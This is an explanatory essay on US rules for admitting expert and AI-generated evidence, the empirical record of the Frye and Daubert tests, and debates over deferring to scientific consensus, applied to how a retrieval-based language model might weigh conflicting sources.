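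### The proposed rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not cover a conclusion produced by a machine. If an expert relies on an AI system, the judge can examine that reliance under the rule. But a party might instead call someone who ran a face through a recognition program and knows nothing about how it works. Furman explains that Rule 702 does not clearly cover this testimony, even though the program does what an expert would otherwise do. The committee wrote a draft Rule 707 to address this problem.

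A different draft had also been numbered Rule 707 a few years earlier. Capra wrote it after the 2017 symposium, and it concerned forensic experts, not AI. It would have required studies showing that a method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate, as well as proof that the examiner could apply it. The committee rejected it, partly because it overlapped with Rule 702 and partly because "forensic" had no settled definition.

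The committee released the AI draft for public comment in August 2025. The draft would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert whenever they would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the draft addressed a speculative future need. Others worried that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. She seems right, since the draft would have added a condition to a practice that no rule clearly forbids.

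The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (*Meeting Agenda*, 2026), then revised the text in May 2026. Most commenters had found "machine-generated" too broad, so the new version refers to artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to notify the other side.

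An accompanying note adapts the reliability factors to software. The judge would consider whether the training data represented the population in the case, whether anyone had validated the system in similar conditions, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output. The party offering it could overcome this with an expert's account of how the developer trained the system and with validation studies showing a low error rate. This exception is sensible because few experts could trace a large model's answer step by step.

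The committee decided to consult technical experts in the autumn before seeking comment on the revised draft. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ, a group that lobbies on court rules, wrote in its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the October symposium would consider whether the rule was needed at all. By late 2026, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

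Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, already describes the proposal as dead in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally bars a witness from repeating in court what another person told her, to cover what an AI system told her. The existing exceptions would determine which AI statements are still admitted. The committee had doubted that hearsay law would help, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin points out that no rule currently squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime.

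## How the two tests have worked in court

Lawyers and legislators have argued for three decades over whether courts should use *Frye* or *Daubert* because they expect the choice to affect who wins. Researchers have tested this by surveying judges, coding published opinions and tracking where defendants prefer to be sued. Their data show a good deal about how strict judges are, but very little about how often they are right.

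### Where defendants prefer to be sued

Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, measured the effect of the two tests by how often defendants moved cases from state to federal court, rather than by rulings. A company sued in state court by a resident of another state can often make this move, called removal. State law still determines whether the company is liable, but the federal evidence rules apply, and since 1993 these have meant *Daubert*. A defendant in a *Frye* state can therefore exchange one test for the other. If defence lawyers think *Daubert* is harder on plaintiffs' experts, they have a reason to remove cases, and removals should fall once the state adopts *Daubert* too, because that reason is gone.

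This measure is useful because a defendant has to decide within 30 days, before most cases settle and before any judge writes an opinion. Only 2.9% of state tort cases (suits over injuries and similar harms) went to trial in 1991–92, so a researcher who reads only rulings misses most of them.

Cheng and Yoon began with Connecticut, which switched to *Daubert* in 1997, and five nearby New York counties, which kept *Frye*. Averaging their yearly figures, Connecticut defendants removed 0.31% of tort cases in 1994–96 and 0.30% in 1998–2000. In the New York counties the rate rose from 0.57% to 0.71%. If Connecticut would otherwise have followed New York's trend, the effect of switching is the difference between the two changes:

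(0.30 − 0.31) − (0.71 − 0.57) = −0.15 percentage points

The difference is in the direction one would expect if *Daubert* is stricter. But Connecticut had only 48 to 64 removals a year, and Cheng and Yoon found that the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

They then compared 16 states from 1994 to 2000, adjusting for differences between states and between years. The estimated effect of *Daubert* was a drop of 0.005 percentage points, practically nothing. They concluded that a state's choice of test may make no difference in practice. In their view, the *Daubert* decision made judges everywhere more wary of bad science, including judges who still applied *Frye*.

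That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The estimate's margin of error runs from a drop of 0.18 percentage points to a rise of 0.17. Since the average removal rate under *Frye* was about 0.78%, the data are compatible with a change of roughly a fifth in either direction. The figures also combine every kind of tort, from ordinary car accident cases, which seldom depend on disputed science, to suits against drug manufacturers, which often do. Cheng and Yoon wanted to analyze product liability cases separately, but the state and federal databases defined the category so inconsistently that some removal rates came out above 100%.

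In *The Stricter Standard*, Jurs and DeVito (2013) used the same databases, covering about four million cases, and got the opposite result. They liked the measure but objected to how Cheng and Yoon calculated it. They also thought that states that adopted a *Daubert*-like test before the federal courts did should not be grouped with states that switched afterwards, because only in the later group would a switch remove an existing reason to go to federal court.

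Jurs and DeVito looked first at 13 states that still used *Frye* when the federal courts switched to *Daubert*. Removed cases rose from 25.9% to 32.7% of the tort cases in federal court. When some of these states later adopted *Daubert*, the share fell from 30.3% to 25.1%. (These percentages are far larger than Cheng and Yoon's because they are shares of federal cases, and state courts receive about 30 tort cases for every one filed in federal court.) Jurs and DeVito say the results show "unequivocally" that defendants regard *Daubert* as the stricter test.

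The word is too strong. When they divided by state filings instead, as Cheng and Yoon had done, the fall after a state's switch was no longer significant. Their preferred measure can also change when defendants behave no differently, because removed cases become a larger share of the federal caseload if plaintiffs file fewer cases there directly. And since every federal court changed over at once in 1993, there was no unaffected group to compare the first rise with. Defence lawyers plausibly came to see federal courts as tougher on experts, but it is still unsettled whether a state changes much by switching tests.

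Both pairs of researchers used records from the Federal Judicial Center (the federal courts' research agency) and the National Center for State Courts. Cheng and Yoon's grant came from a project financed largely by a fund that a court had set up in the breast-implant litigation. There is no sign that the funding affected the result.

### Rulings before and after *Daubert*

The Federal Judicial Center also surveyed all active federal trial judges in 1991 and 1998 and received 335 and 303 usable replies. Each judge described his or her most recent civil trial with expert witnesses. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports that judges limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25% of these trials in the 1991 survey and 41% in the 1998 survey.

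This is probably the best evidence that federal judges became stricter, and it may understate the change. The survey covered only trials in which at least one expert testified, so a case that ended because the judge excluded every expert wasn't counted. But the response rate fell from 65% to 51%. Krafka and colleagues compared prompt replies with late ones and found no sign that the judges who didn't reply were different, though they admit this can't settle the matter.

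Judges who excluded testimony seldom cited the factors listed in *Daubert*. In 1998 they most often said that the testimony was irrelevant (47%), that the witness was unqualified (42%) or that the testimony would not help the jury (40%). They could have given any of these reasons before *Daubert*. Only 18% cited unreliable principles or methods. Fewer than 8% cited a lack of acceptance, peer review or testing, and fewer than 2% cited an error rate or a theory that could not be falsified. The Supreme Court seems to have made judges more willing to exclude experts without getting them to use the factors it listed.

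One explanation is that the reliability factors did not suit most witnesses. Scientists such as chemists and toxicologists made up less than 8% of the 1,281 experts in the 1998 trials. Doctors and mental health specialists made up over 40%, and economist was the most common single profession. An economist's estimate of lost wages does not have an error rate in the sense that a laboratory test does.

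The survey also shows that courts depend heavily on the parties to object. Nobody disputed admissibility in 46% of the 1998 trials, and judges raised the issue on their own in only 3%. The 3% may be the more relevant figure for a retrieval system. No opposing party objects to its sources, so if it waits for a challenge, it will hardly ever exclude anything.

In a RAND report, *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence*, Dixon and Gill (2001) counted challenges in 399 federal trial court opinions from 1980 to mid-1999 instead of asking judges to remember them. According to Jurs (2015), in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, the chance that reliability was at issue rose from 68–71% in the four years before *Daubert* to 76–89% in the four years after. Judges also found experts unreliable more often.

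These figures are not shares of all cases, because Dixon and Gill collected only opinions about challenges to expert evidence. Jurs surveyed trial judges in six states and asked how often they saw a challenge to reliability in cases with experts. About a third said less than 1% of the time, and another third said between 1% and 5%. Some of the gap may exist because his respondents were state judges working more than a decade later, but most of it probably exists because Dixon and Gill studied published disputes, while Jurs asked about judges' ordinary work.

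### Criminal appeals

Criminal courts show less change. Groscup, Penrod and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, coded 693 state and federal criminal appeals from the five and a half years on either side of the *Daubert* decision. Trial judges had admitted 75.4% of the experts in the earlier cases and 72.2% in the later ones, a difference that was not significant. Cheng and Yoon cite a smaller study by Jensen (2003), who compared 32 state appeals involving three kinds of scientific evidence. States differed widely in what they admitted, but the differences did not correspond to whether they used *Frye* or *Daubert*.

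Groscup and colleagues also counted the words that appeals judges spent on each subject. Discussion of the *Daubert* decision rose from an average of 37 words per opinion to 218, while discussion of *Frye* fell from 136 to 23. But judges largely ignored what was new in *Daubert*. The average for error rates was 7 words both before and after the decision, and most opinions did not mention error rates at all.

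In the appeals studied, trial judges had admitted 95.8% of the prosecution's experts and 7.8% of the defence's. Most of this gap could come from which rulings get appealed, rather than from bias. Private parties, in effect convicted defendants, brought 97% of the appeals. A defendant can complain that the judge admitted a prosecution expert or excluded a defence expert. He has no reason to complain if the judge let his own expert testify, so those rulings seldom appear in the sample, and it would show a large gap even if judges treated both sides equally.

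Selection explains less of the difference between kinds of testimony. Trial judges admitted 90% of "technical" experts, nearly all of whom testified on police procedure, such as how drug dealers operate, but only 60% of scientific experts. Selection may still affect this comparison, because defendants might appeal more readily against some kinds of expert than others. The gap is at least consistent with the worry that courts examine unfamiliar science more closely than familiar testimony from the police.

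### What judges understand and what they use

The reliability-factor test assumes that judges can apply the factors. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) tested this by asking a representative sample of 400 state judges what the *Daubert* factors meant and how they would apply them. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate.

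They also disagreed about the purpose of the decision. Jurs and DeVito report from the same survey that 32% thought the Supreme Court meant to raise the threshold for admission, 23% thought it meant to lower it, and 36% thought it meant to do neither.

The 5% and 4% may understate how well judges can assess scientific evidence. The interviewers marked explanations that judges gave over the telephone, while a judge in a real case has written arguments from both sides and time to read them. Nearly half of the judges sat in *Frye* states, where the factors did not bind them. A judge may also recognise a badly designed experiment without being able to explain falsifiability. But error rate is not an obscure idea, so these reasons probably explain only part of the result.

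Judges seem to rely on the factors they find easier. In Gatowski and colleagues' survey, 93% called general acceptance useful and 92% said the same of peer review. When Jurs asked a similar question years later, 96% of judges found general acceptance helpful, the highest figure for any factor, and 70% found error rate helpful, the lowest. The order of preference had barely changed, although only 158 of the 996 judges he invited completed the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in expert evidence than their colleagues. If judges under *Daubert* mostly ask what the field accepts, the two tests will often lead to the same result, which would help to explain why Cheng and Yoon found so little difference.

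Meixner and Seidman Diamond (2014), in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, think this picture is unfair to judges. They examined 208 federal trial court cases and counted a passage as error-rate analysis whenever the judge directly assessed whether the expert's method was valid, even if no number appeared. For example, a judge who writes that an engineer's inspection could not distinguish a defective tyre from a worn one is saying something about how often the method will go wrong, without giving a rate. Counted this way, error was the factor that judges discussed most often and at greatest length, and their analysis of it predicted whether they admitted the evidence.

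This is a useful correction to the surveys. It also fits the Federal Judicial Center's figures, in which judges cited unreliable methods much more often than error rates. But the finding depends heavily on the broad definition, since almost any criticism of a method is a criticism of its accuracy. A written opinion also contains the reasons a judge is willing to publish, which may not be the ones that persuaded her. If judges write more about a method's flaws once they have decided to exclude it, the length of the discussion will predict the ruling without having caused it. Meixner and Seidman Diamond do establish that many federal judges try to assess the science itself, but they did not test whether those assessments were correct.

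Judges can appoint independent experts to help them, but few do. In the 1998 federal survey, 74% of judges said they did not appoint their own experts in civil cases. Of the 118 judges in Jurs's survey who had ruled on a challenge to reliability, only nine had ever used an independent expert. *The State of Science in the Courtroom* (Petroff, 2025), by a scientist who worked at the Federal Judicial Center, describes judges who still struggle to reach definite decisions on uncertain evidence.

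### The forensic-science record

*Daubert* should have made the most difference in forensic identification, because many of the field's methods had long been accepted but little tested. Fradella, O'Neill and Fogarty (2004), in *The Impact of Daubert on Forensic Science*, reviewed federal cases decided after *Kumho Tire* extended the test to all experts. They describe how Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, took the factors literally and in January 2002 became the first judge to exclude fingerprint identification as unreliable, but reversed himself in March.

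Two scientific bodies later made the kind of assessment that judges had mostly avoided. In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a committee of the National Research Council concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect a trace consistently to a particular person. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology described the testing needed to show this. If a method depends on an examiner's judgement, researchers must give examiners samples whose origin the researchers already know, and count the mistakes.

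Fingerprint comparison passed this test, but the council warned that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306, as calculated from one study, or 1 in 18, from another. Matching bullets to guns fell short because only one suitable study existed, and bite-mark comparison was far from passing.

Courts have only partly followed these conclusions. The county judge who admitted bite-mark testimony because its practitioners had written guidelines did so in 2017, a year after the council's report. Other courts have admitted forensic evidence but limited what an examiner may claim. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's gun. That limit is sensible for a method that can narrow the possibilities but has not been shown to identify a single weapon. A retrieval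 system could similarly cite a source for a limited claim instead of accepting or rejecting everything in it.

Reputation helps to explain why familiar methods survive. *What Do the Gatekeepers See?* reports interviews with 41 judges in a *Frye* state and finds that the general reputation of forensic evidence strongly influenced them. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), a national survey by CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, gives a more mixed picture. Judges rated DNA the most reliable kind of forensic evidence and bite marks and shoeprints the least, which broadly agrees with the scientific reports. They tended to underestimate the error rates of most methods, but by much less than lay people or lawyers did, and by less than some forensic practitioners did.

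Judges with more training also reported excluding more evidence. Training may have made them stricter, or judges who were already sceptical may have sought more training. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither would mean that the additional exclusions were correct.

Psychological tests have had even less scrutiny. In *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts*, Neal, Slobogin and colleagues (2019) examined 364 tests that psychologists use in legal work, such as assessing whether a defendant is fit to stand trial. They found that about two-thirds were generally accepted in the field, but only about 40% had generally favourable reviews of their technical quality. Lawyers challenged the tests in 5.1% of a sample of 372 court cases, and rarely challenged the weakest ones. About a third of the challenges succeeded.

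A court using *Frye* could have excluded the one-third of tests that lacked general acceptance, and a court using *Daubert* could have questioned the larger number with poor reviews. In nearly all the cases, no one asked the judge to do either. How often someone invokes a rule may matter more than which rule the court uses.

### Whether the rulings were right

An exclusion rate measures how many experts judges turned away, but not whether those experts used unsound methods. Suppose 20 of 100 experts use unsound methods, and two judges each exclude 41 of the 100. One judge might catch all 20 and lose 21 sound experts as well. The other, excluding at random, would catch about 8 of the unsound experts and lose about 33 sound ones. Dixon and Gill acknowledged that they could not tell whether closer scrutiny had led to better outcomes.

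The rate can also fall because a rule is working and lawyers offer fewer weak experts. Lawyers who expect a judge to exclude an expert may not hire one, or may drop the expert before trial. In the Federal Judicial Center's 1999 survey of lawyers, about a third had clients who retained at least one expert who never testified. Of these lawyers, 15% said the judge had excluded an expert, but 56% had expected an expert to testify and then decided against it. Some may have done so because of cost or a change of strategy, but others presumably expected the judge to exclude the expert, and a count of rulings would miss those cases.

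Most of the court data are also old. The removal studies end in 2000, and all of the counts described here predate the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, so they can't show whether judges have become stricter since then. Appeals court rulings have been mixed, as *Engilis* and *Sommerville* show. A tally of rulings from one busy area of law would not answer the question either. Patent-damages experts, for instance, mostly argue about royalties and licences, and all intellectual property cases made up only 10% of the trials in the 1998 federal survey.

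Most of the mistakes that come to light are cases where a court admitted bad evidence. If bad forensic evidence sends an innocent person to prison, DNA may eventually expose the error, as it has in some bite-mark cases. But after a court excludes a sound expert, the case usually ends or settles, and nobody has much reason to check the decision. The known mistakes therefore make courts look too lenient, whether or not they are. The operator of a retrieval system can look for both kinds of mistake by keeping the documents that a rule excludes, answering a sample of questions with and without them, and comparing both sets of answers with independently established facts.

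## Whether a non-expert should judge the science or follow the experts

Few of the judges in the surveys could explain an error rate. The usual remedy is training, but Edward Cheng, the law professor who wrote the first removal study with Yoon, thinks it can't work. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), he proposes that courts stop assessing scientific methods and instead find out what the relevant experts believe.

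### Cheng's argument

Cheng starts from Learned Hand's question of how jurors who need an expert can choose between two of them, and he sees two answers. The experts can teach the court enough to decide for itself, which is the approach *Daubert* mostly relies on, or the court can defer to somebody who already knows.

He argues that a trial is too short for a judge to acquire the background needed to read a field's research, since students take years to do so and a judge may have a few days. He cites experiments in which judges admitted expert evidence at the same rate whether or not the underlying study was valid, and mock jurors missed confounders, which are hidden differences between groups that could explain a result. He adds that a judge would need more expertise than either of two specialists to choose between them on the merits. A checklist such as the *Daubert* factors doesn't solve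 this, because if non-experts could settle scientific questions by formula, scientists would not need their training.

Cheng thinks, however, that ordinary people can find out what an expert community believes. A juror who cannot tell whether a drug causes heart attacks can still decide which witness is accurately reporting what cardiologists think. Systematic reviews, which assess all the studies on a question, and reports from scientific bodies would help jurors decide.

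He claims that experts are more likely to be right than a layperson, not that they are always right. The scientific community is more reliable than any one expert, who may be biased or incompetent, and the parties tend to hire from the extremes. The jury should therefore decide whether the community believes that the drug causes the disease, instead of whether it does. Under his draft Rule 702A, if the community believes a specialised fact, "then that fact is established accordingly". The rule covers only facts, so scientists would determine whether a chemical causes cancer, but jurors would still determine whether its maker was careless.

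One of Cheng's examples fits his theory badly. In *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy* (1996), Judge Richard Posner, a former law professor, upheld the exclusion of a distinguished cardiologist who had linked a nicotine patch to a heart attack. Cheng finds it bizarre that a law professor should correct a medical professor on medicine. But under Cheng's theory, the cardiologist's personal opinion deserves no deference. The court should ask whether other cardiologists agreed with him, and Cheng doesn't report whether they did.

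### How the rule differs from *Frye*

Under *Frye*, jurors may ignore an expert whose testimony the judge has admitted. Under Cheng's rule, the jurors themselves decide what the experts believe and must then accept it. The rule also covers whether a field accepts a particular fact, not just a technique, so it governs the conclusion as well as the evidence.

Suppose a patient sues over a drug, and the experts on both sides used accepted statistical methods. Under *Frye*, both may testify, and the jury can side with either. Under Cheng's rule, if the field believes the drug is harmless, the patient loses on that point even if the jury finds her expert more persuasive.

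Cheng objects that under *Frye* a plaintiff whose theory lacks broad acceptance usually loses, even if the field hasn't rejected it. Under his rule, the jury decides when the field is divided, ideally by choosing one of the existing schools of thought rather than inventing its own. He admits that the result may be little better than a coin flip.

For a retrieval system, *Frye* would determine which sources the model may use, while Cheng's consensus rule would determine which answer it may give. Under Cheng's rule, the system could retrieve and describe a dissenting study but could not adopt its conclusion while the field rejects it.

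### How hard it is to find the consensus

Cheng's proposal depends on the consensus being easier to identify than the truth. Evans (2022), a sociologist who studies expertise, doubts that jurors can identify the consensus in a reply also called *The Consensus Rule*. He points out that experts agree more readily on a modest claim, such as that two things are correlated, than on a bold one, such as that one causes the other. A witness can therefore overstate a consensus by slightly changing the claim.

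In 1997 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified silica, a mineral dust, as a known human carcinogen. *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule*, a Schachtman Law blog post by the lawyer Nathan Schachtman, quotes a member of the working group who said that the decision was not unanimous. The member wrote that the group would probably not have reached it without being told to consider hazard (whether a substance can cause cancer) and not risk (how likely it is to do so at a given exposure). A lawyer who cites the classification to show that one worker's exposure was dangerous is therefore claiming more than the group agreed on.

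In his article, Cheng overstates statisticians' objections to a common test of significance. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. Cheng, who has a doctorate in statistics, writes that statisticians have concluded that this threshold is "more distortive than helpful", and cites a statement by the American Statistical Association. As Schachtman Law's *Cheng's Proposed Consensus Rule for Expert Witnesses* (2022) points out, the association warns in that statement against basing conclusions only on the threshold and against treating it as a licence to claim a finding. It does not say that the threshold does more harm than good. In 2021 a task force appointed by the association's president endorsed the continued use of significance testing. If a statistician can misreport what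 statisticians believe, jurors who depend on paid witnesses will find it hard to work out what experts believe.

Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, accept deference to experts but would have judges determine whether the experts agree. At a hearing before trial, people who know the field would testify about what its members agree on and how strongly. If the judge found a consensus, the jury would have to follow it. Otherwise *Daubert* would apply. Caudill and colleagues argue that judges encounter many fields over a career and so learn to distinguish mainstream science from outdated or fringe work.

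Evans's earlier reply outlines how such a hearing might end. If the judge found strong agreement that DNA can identify a person, neither side could contest that point, though either could still argue that the laboratory had contaminated the sample. With fingerprints, where examiners and academic critics disagree, the judge would describe the disagreement to the jury.

A hearing would at least let someone challenge a false claim of consensus. But using *Daubert* as the fallback is awkward, because Caudill and colleagues agree with Cheng that judges cannot evaluate science, yet would have them evaluate it exactly where the experts are divided. They answer that judges would probably still exclude fringe views, which is a modest but real benefit.

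### Whether deference abandons the evidence

Schachtman mainly objects that Cheng would reduce science to polling. He argues that a community deserves deference only if its judgements are sound, and that it may never have tested them properly. He asks whether, if a consensus rested on one clinical trial with suspicious data, the losing party could still demand to see the data.

Caudill and colleagues reply that a claimed consensus must be open to challenge, including on the ground that its data are suspect. They are right, but their answer gives up part of Cheng's position, because a judge who decides whether data are suspect is again assessing science.

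Schachtman's favourite example is Avandia, a diabetes drug. In 2007 a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, linked it to heart attacks. Lawsuits followed within days, and an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration recommended stronger warnings. A second meta-analysis did not find the risk. In 2009 a large clinical trial estimated a 14% higher rate of heart attacks, with a margin of error from 20% lower to 63% higher. Schachtman Law goes too far in saying that the trial cleared the drug, because the trial could not rule out a substantial increase.

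The case shows how quickly a prominent paper can look like settled opinion. But one meta-analysis is not a consensus in Cheng's sense, which requires that even experts who disagree with a position recognise it as their community's view. A gatekeeper applying Cheng's rule should have found no consensus in 2007, and the rule would then have offered little guidance.

Forensic science is a harder case for Cheng. He concedes that his rule would have let bite-mark comparison into court for decades and that judges would have ignored its early critics. He replies that *Daubert* did little better in practice, and that judges had no way of knowing the critics were right. He thinks that since the National Research Council's 2009 report, the wider scientific community has disputed traditional forensic methods strongly enough that their practitioners no longer deserve deference. He would still leave the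 dispute to the jury rather than exclude the evidence.

He also rejects an exception for a consensus that seems obviously wrong. In research on predicting dangerousness, statistical rules did better than clinicians, and letting clinicians override the rules reduced accuracy because they made too many exceptions. This is a good reason to avoid a vague exception, but a weaker reason to avoid a condition fixed in advance, such as requiring that someone outside the profession has tested the method. Bite-mark comparison would have failed that condition for most of its history in court.

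### Choosing between two experts

If the field is divided, or nobody has recorded its view, the gatekeeper may have only two experts who contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) discusses how a layperson should decide which to believe. The layperson could try to settle the question directly or assess the experts instead. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls the direct approach "extremely unpromising", since the experts' training gives them the advantage there.

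Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties say about their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Each kind can mislead. An expert who answers every objection while the other avoids them may be a skilled debater with a bad case. Credentials don't help when both experts have them. A financial interest is a reason for caution, but a drug company's scientist may still be right about the drug.

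Track records are the most useful evidence, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. Schachtman Law's *Consensus Rule* similarly points out that anyone can see a rocket blow up, even though building one takes a community of engineers. Many disputed questions have no such visible outcome. If a drug causes one extra heart attack per thousand patients, no patient or doctor will notice without a large study.

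### When agreement is evidence

Counting experts is easy, but Goldman warns that extra experts may add nothing if they only repeat what someone else said.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. Three sources each give the right answer 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and all three call it true. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely. Each source then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3:

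odds = 1 × (0.7/0.3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7

probability = 343/(343 + 27) ≈ 0.93

The claim is now about 93% likely. If two of the sources copied the third, there is only one judgement, and the probability stays at 70%.

Often the reader can't tell whether the sources copied. If copying and independence seem equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agreeing sources are right is about 76%, which is below the midpoint between 70% (if they copied) and 93% (if they were independent). It is lower because agreement is itself a sign of copying, since sources that copy always agree and independent sources often don't.

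Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about sources that are not independent is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that people can choose what to copy. Suppose a medical website repeats 90% of the true claims it sees in a journal but only 60% of the false ones. If a claim in the journal was 70% likely to be true, its appearance on the website raises this to about 78%. The website has run no experiments, but its choice of what to repeat provides some evidence, which it would not do if the website repeated everything.

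Scientists in one field are never fully independent, since they read the same textbooks and often rely on the same data. Agreement among a thousand toxicologists is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent witnesses. Drawing on the philosopher Allan Hazlett, Cheng gives a better reason to trust a scientific consensus than the number of experts. He argues that a consensus claim is likely to be true because it has survived testing and criticism. On this view, agreement counts for most when people had the means and motive to prove the claim wrong. By that standard, the forensic dentists' agreement about bite marks was weak evidence.

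A retrieval system should trace pages back to the studies they rely on. A site that repeats a study might add a little weight to it if the site is selective about what it repeats.

### What a judge needs to know about science

The alternative to following experts is to judge their methods. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Daubert*, citing the philosopher Karl Popper in support of asking whether a theory is testable. Popper had pointed out that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. He concluded that scientists should make bold claims and try to refute them.

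Haack (2010), in *Federal Philosophy of Science*, calls the Court's reliance on Popper "downright bizarre". Popper denied that evidence could ever show a scientific claim to be true, probable or reliable. If he was right, a fingerprint examiner could pass a thousand tests without giving a judge any reason to trust the next result. But a judge must decide whether to trust it, so Popper's theory cannot supply the test of reliability the Court wanted.

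Haack thinks courts are right to look for reliability, and that many federal judges have misread Popper in a way that brings them closer to the truth than he was. A judge does not need Popper's philosophy to ask how many mistakes examiners made when researchers tested them. Cheng's claim that lay people cannot assess methods is therefore too broad. It holds for a dispute over how to analyse conflicting drug studies, but much less for a technique that researchers have tested directly under realistic conditions.

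### Whether an AI system is a layperson

Cheng argues against having judges evaluate science because they lack the time and training. A language model has already been trained on a large body of scientific writing, and today's leading models can answer questions about toxicology and statistics better than almost any judge. The premise that the gatekeeper is a layperson is therefore reasonable for a court but doubtful for a retrieval system.

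Cheng's evidence on software does little to restore the premise. He cites the poor accuracy of online symptom checkers to show that a fixed procedure cannot replace medical judgement, though he accepts that artificial intelligence might improve. Language models do not work through a fixed list of symptoms, so the symptom checkers' errors are little evidence about language models.

Caudill and colleagues give a better reason for caution. They distinguish knowledge gained by reading a field's papers from expertise gained by spending time with its specialists. A person who only reads the papers may not know which ones the specialists ignore. Language models don't fit neatly into either category, because they learn largely from text, but that text includes reviews, arguments and informal discussions among specialists as well as papers. Researchers never write down some of what they think of a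 weak study, so a model may miss it.

*Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes Goldman's distinction between "weak expertise", which is expertise on a field's literature, and "meta-expertise", which is expertise on who the field's experts are. A good model clearly has a lot of weak expertise. But it can report what every published review concluded without being able to find the flaw in a new study, and assessing methods requires finding flaws.

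A model should count as a competent assessor only if it is right more often than a program that defers to experts by looking up the latest systematic review. A model could easily assess science better than judges do and still be wrong more often than that program. A fair test would use studies that later research confirmed or overturned after the model's training ended, so that the model could not simply remember the outcome. The results would provide the kind of track record Goldman describes, which people could check without understanding the model's reasoning.

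The questions on which the model disagrees with the experts matter most. Suppose it answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagrees with the experts on 50. If it is right on 20 of those, the experts are right on the other 30, and following them every time would have given ten more correct answers. The model's overall score would be only one percentage point lower than the experts', so it could look like an expert even though its independent judgement made its answers worse.

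The model should also respond to a study's method, not its presentation. To test this, researchers could adapt the experiments on judges that Cheng cites. They could give a model two versions of a study that differ only in whether there is a proper control group, and check that its assessment changes. They could then change only the name of the journal and check that its assessment of the method stays the same. Other experiments have examined the separate question of how models treat such cues without instructions.

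Three copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may add almost nothing to the 70% in the calculation above. A model trained on a field's papers may also share the field's errors, in which case its agreement with the field is weak evidence that the field is right.

An operator would need these results separately for each field, because a model that can find errors in drug trials may be poor at judging firearms comparison. It would also need to test how well the model identifies a consensus, for instance by comparing the model's reports with surveys of specialists. A model that has passed only the consensus test should report what the experts believe and mention any doubts about their methods, but not base its answer on those doubts.

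## How language models weigh sources when given no rule

When two retrieved pages contradict each other and the operator has given no rule for choosing between them, the model still has to answer. To find out what affects the answer, researchers have given models contradictory documents and changed one feature at a time, such as the name of the source. The results differ considerably between the small open models used in most of these studies and the large commercial models of late 2026.

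### Whose version the model gives

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting records about fictional people, buildings, companies and events. In one pair, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and another gives 14 August 1987. The researchers attributed the records to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. They made up both the facts and the sources because a model might otherwise answer from its training instead of the records, and that training might have biased it for or against real newspapers.

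The model first sees the two tables with no sources, then sees them again with a source attached to each. Both times the researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to answer A:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.50 when the tables have no sources, and 0.62 when the table with that date comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for one of the dates. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position on the page.

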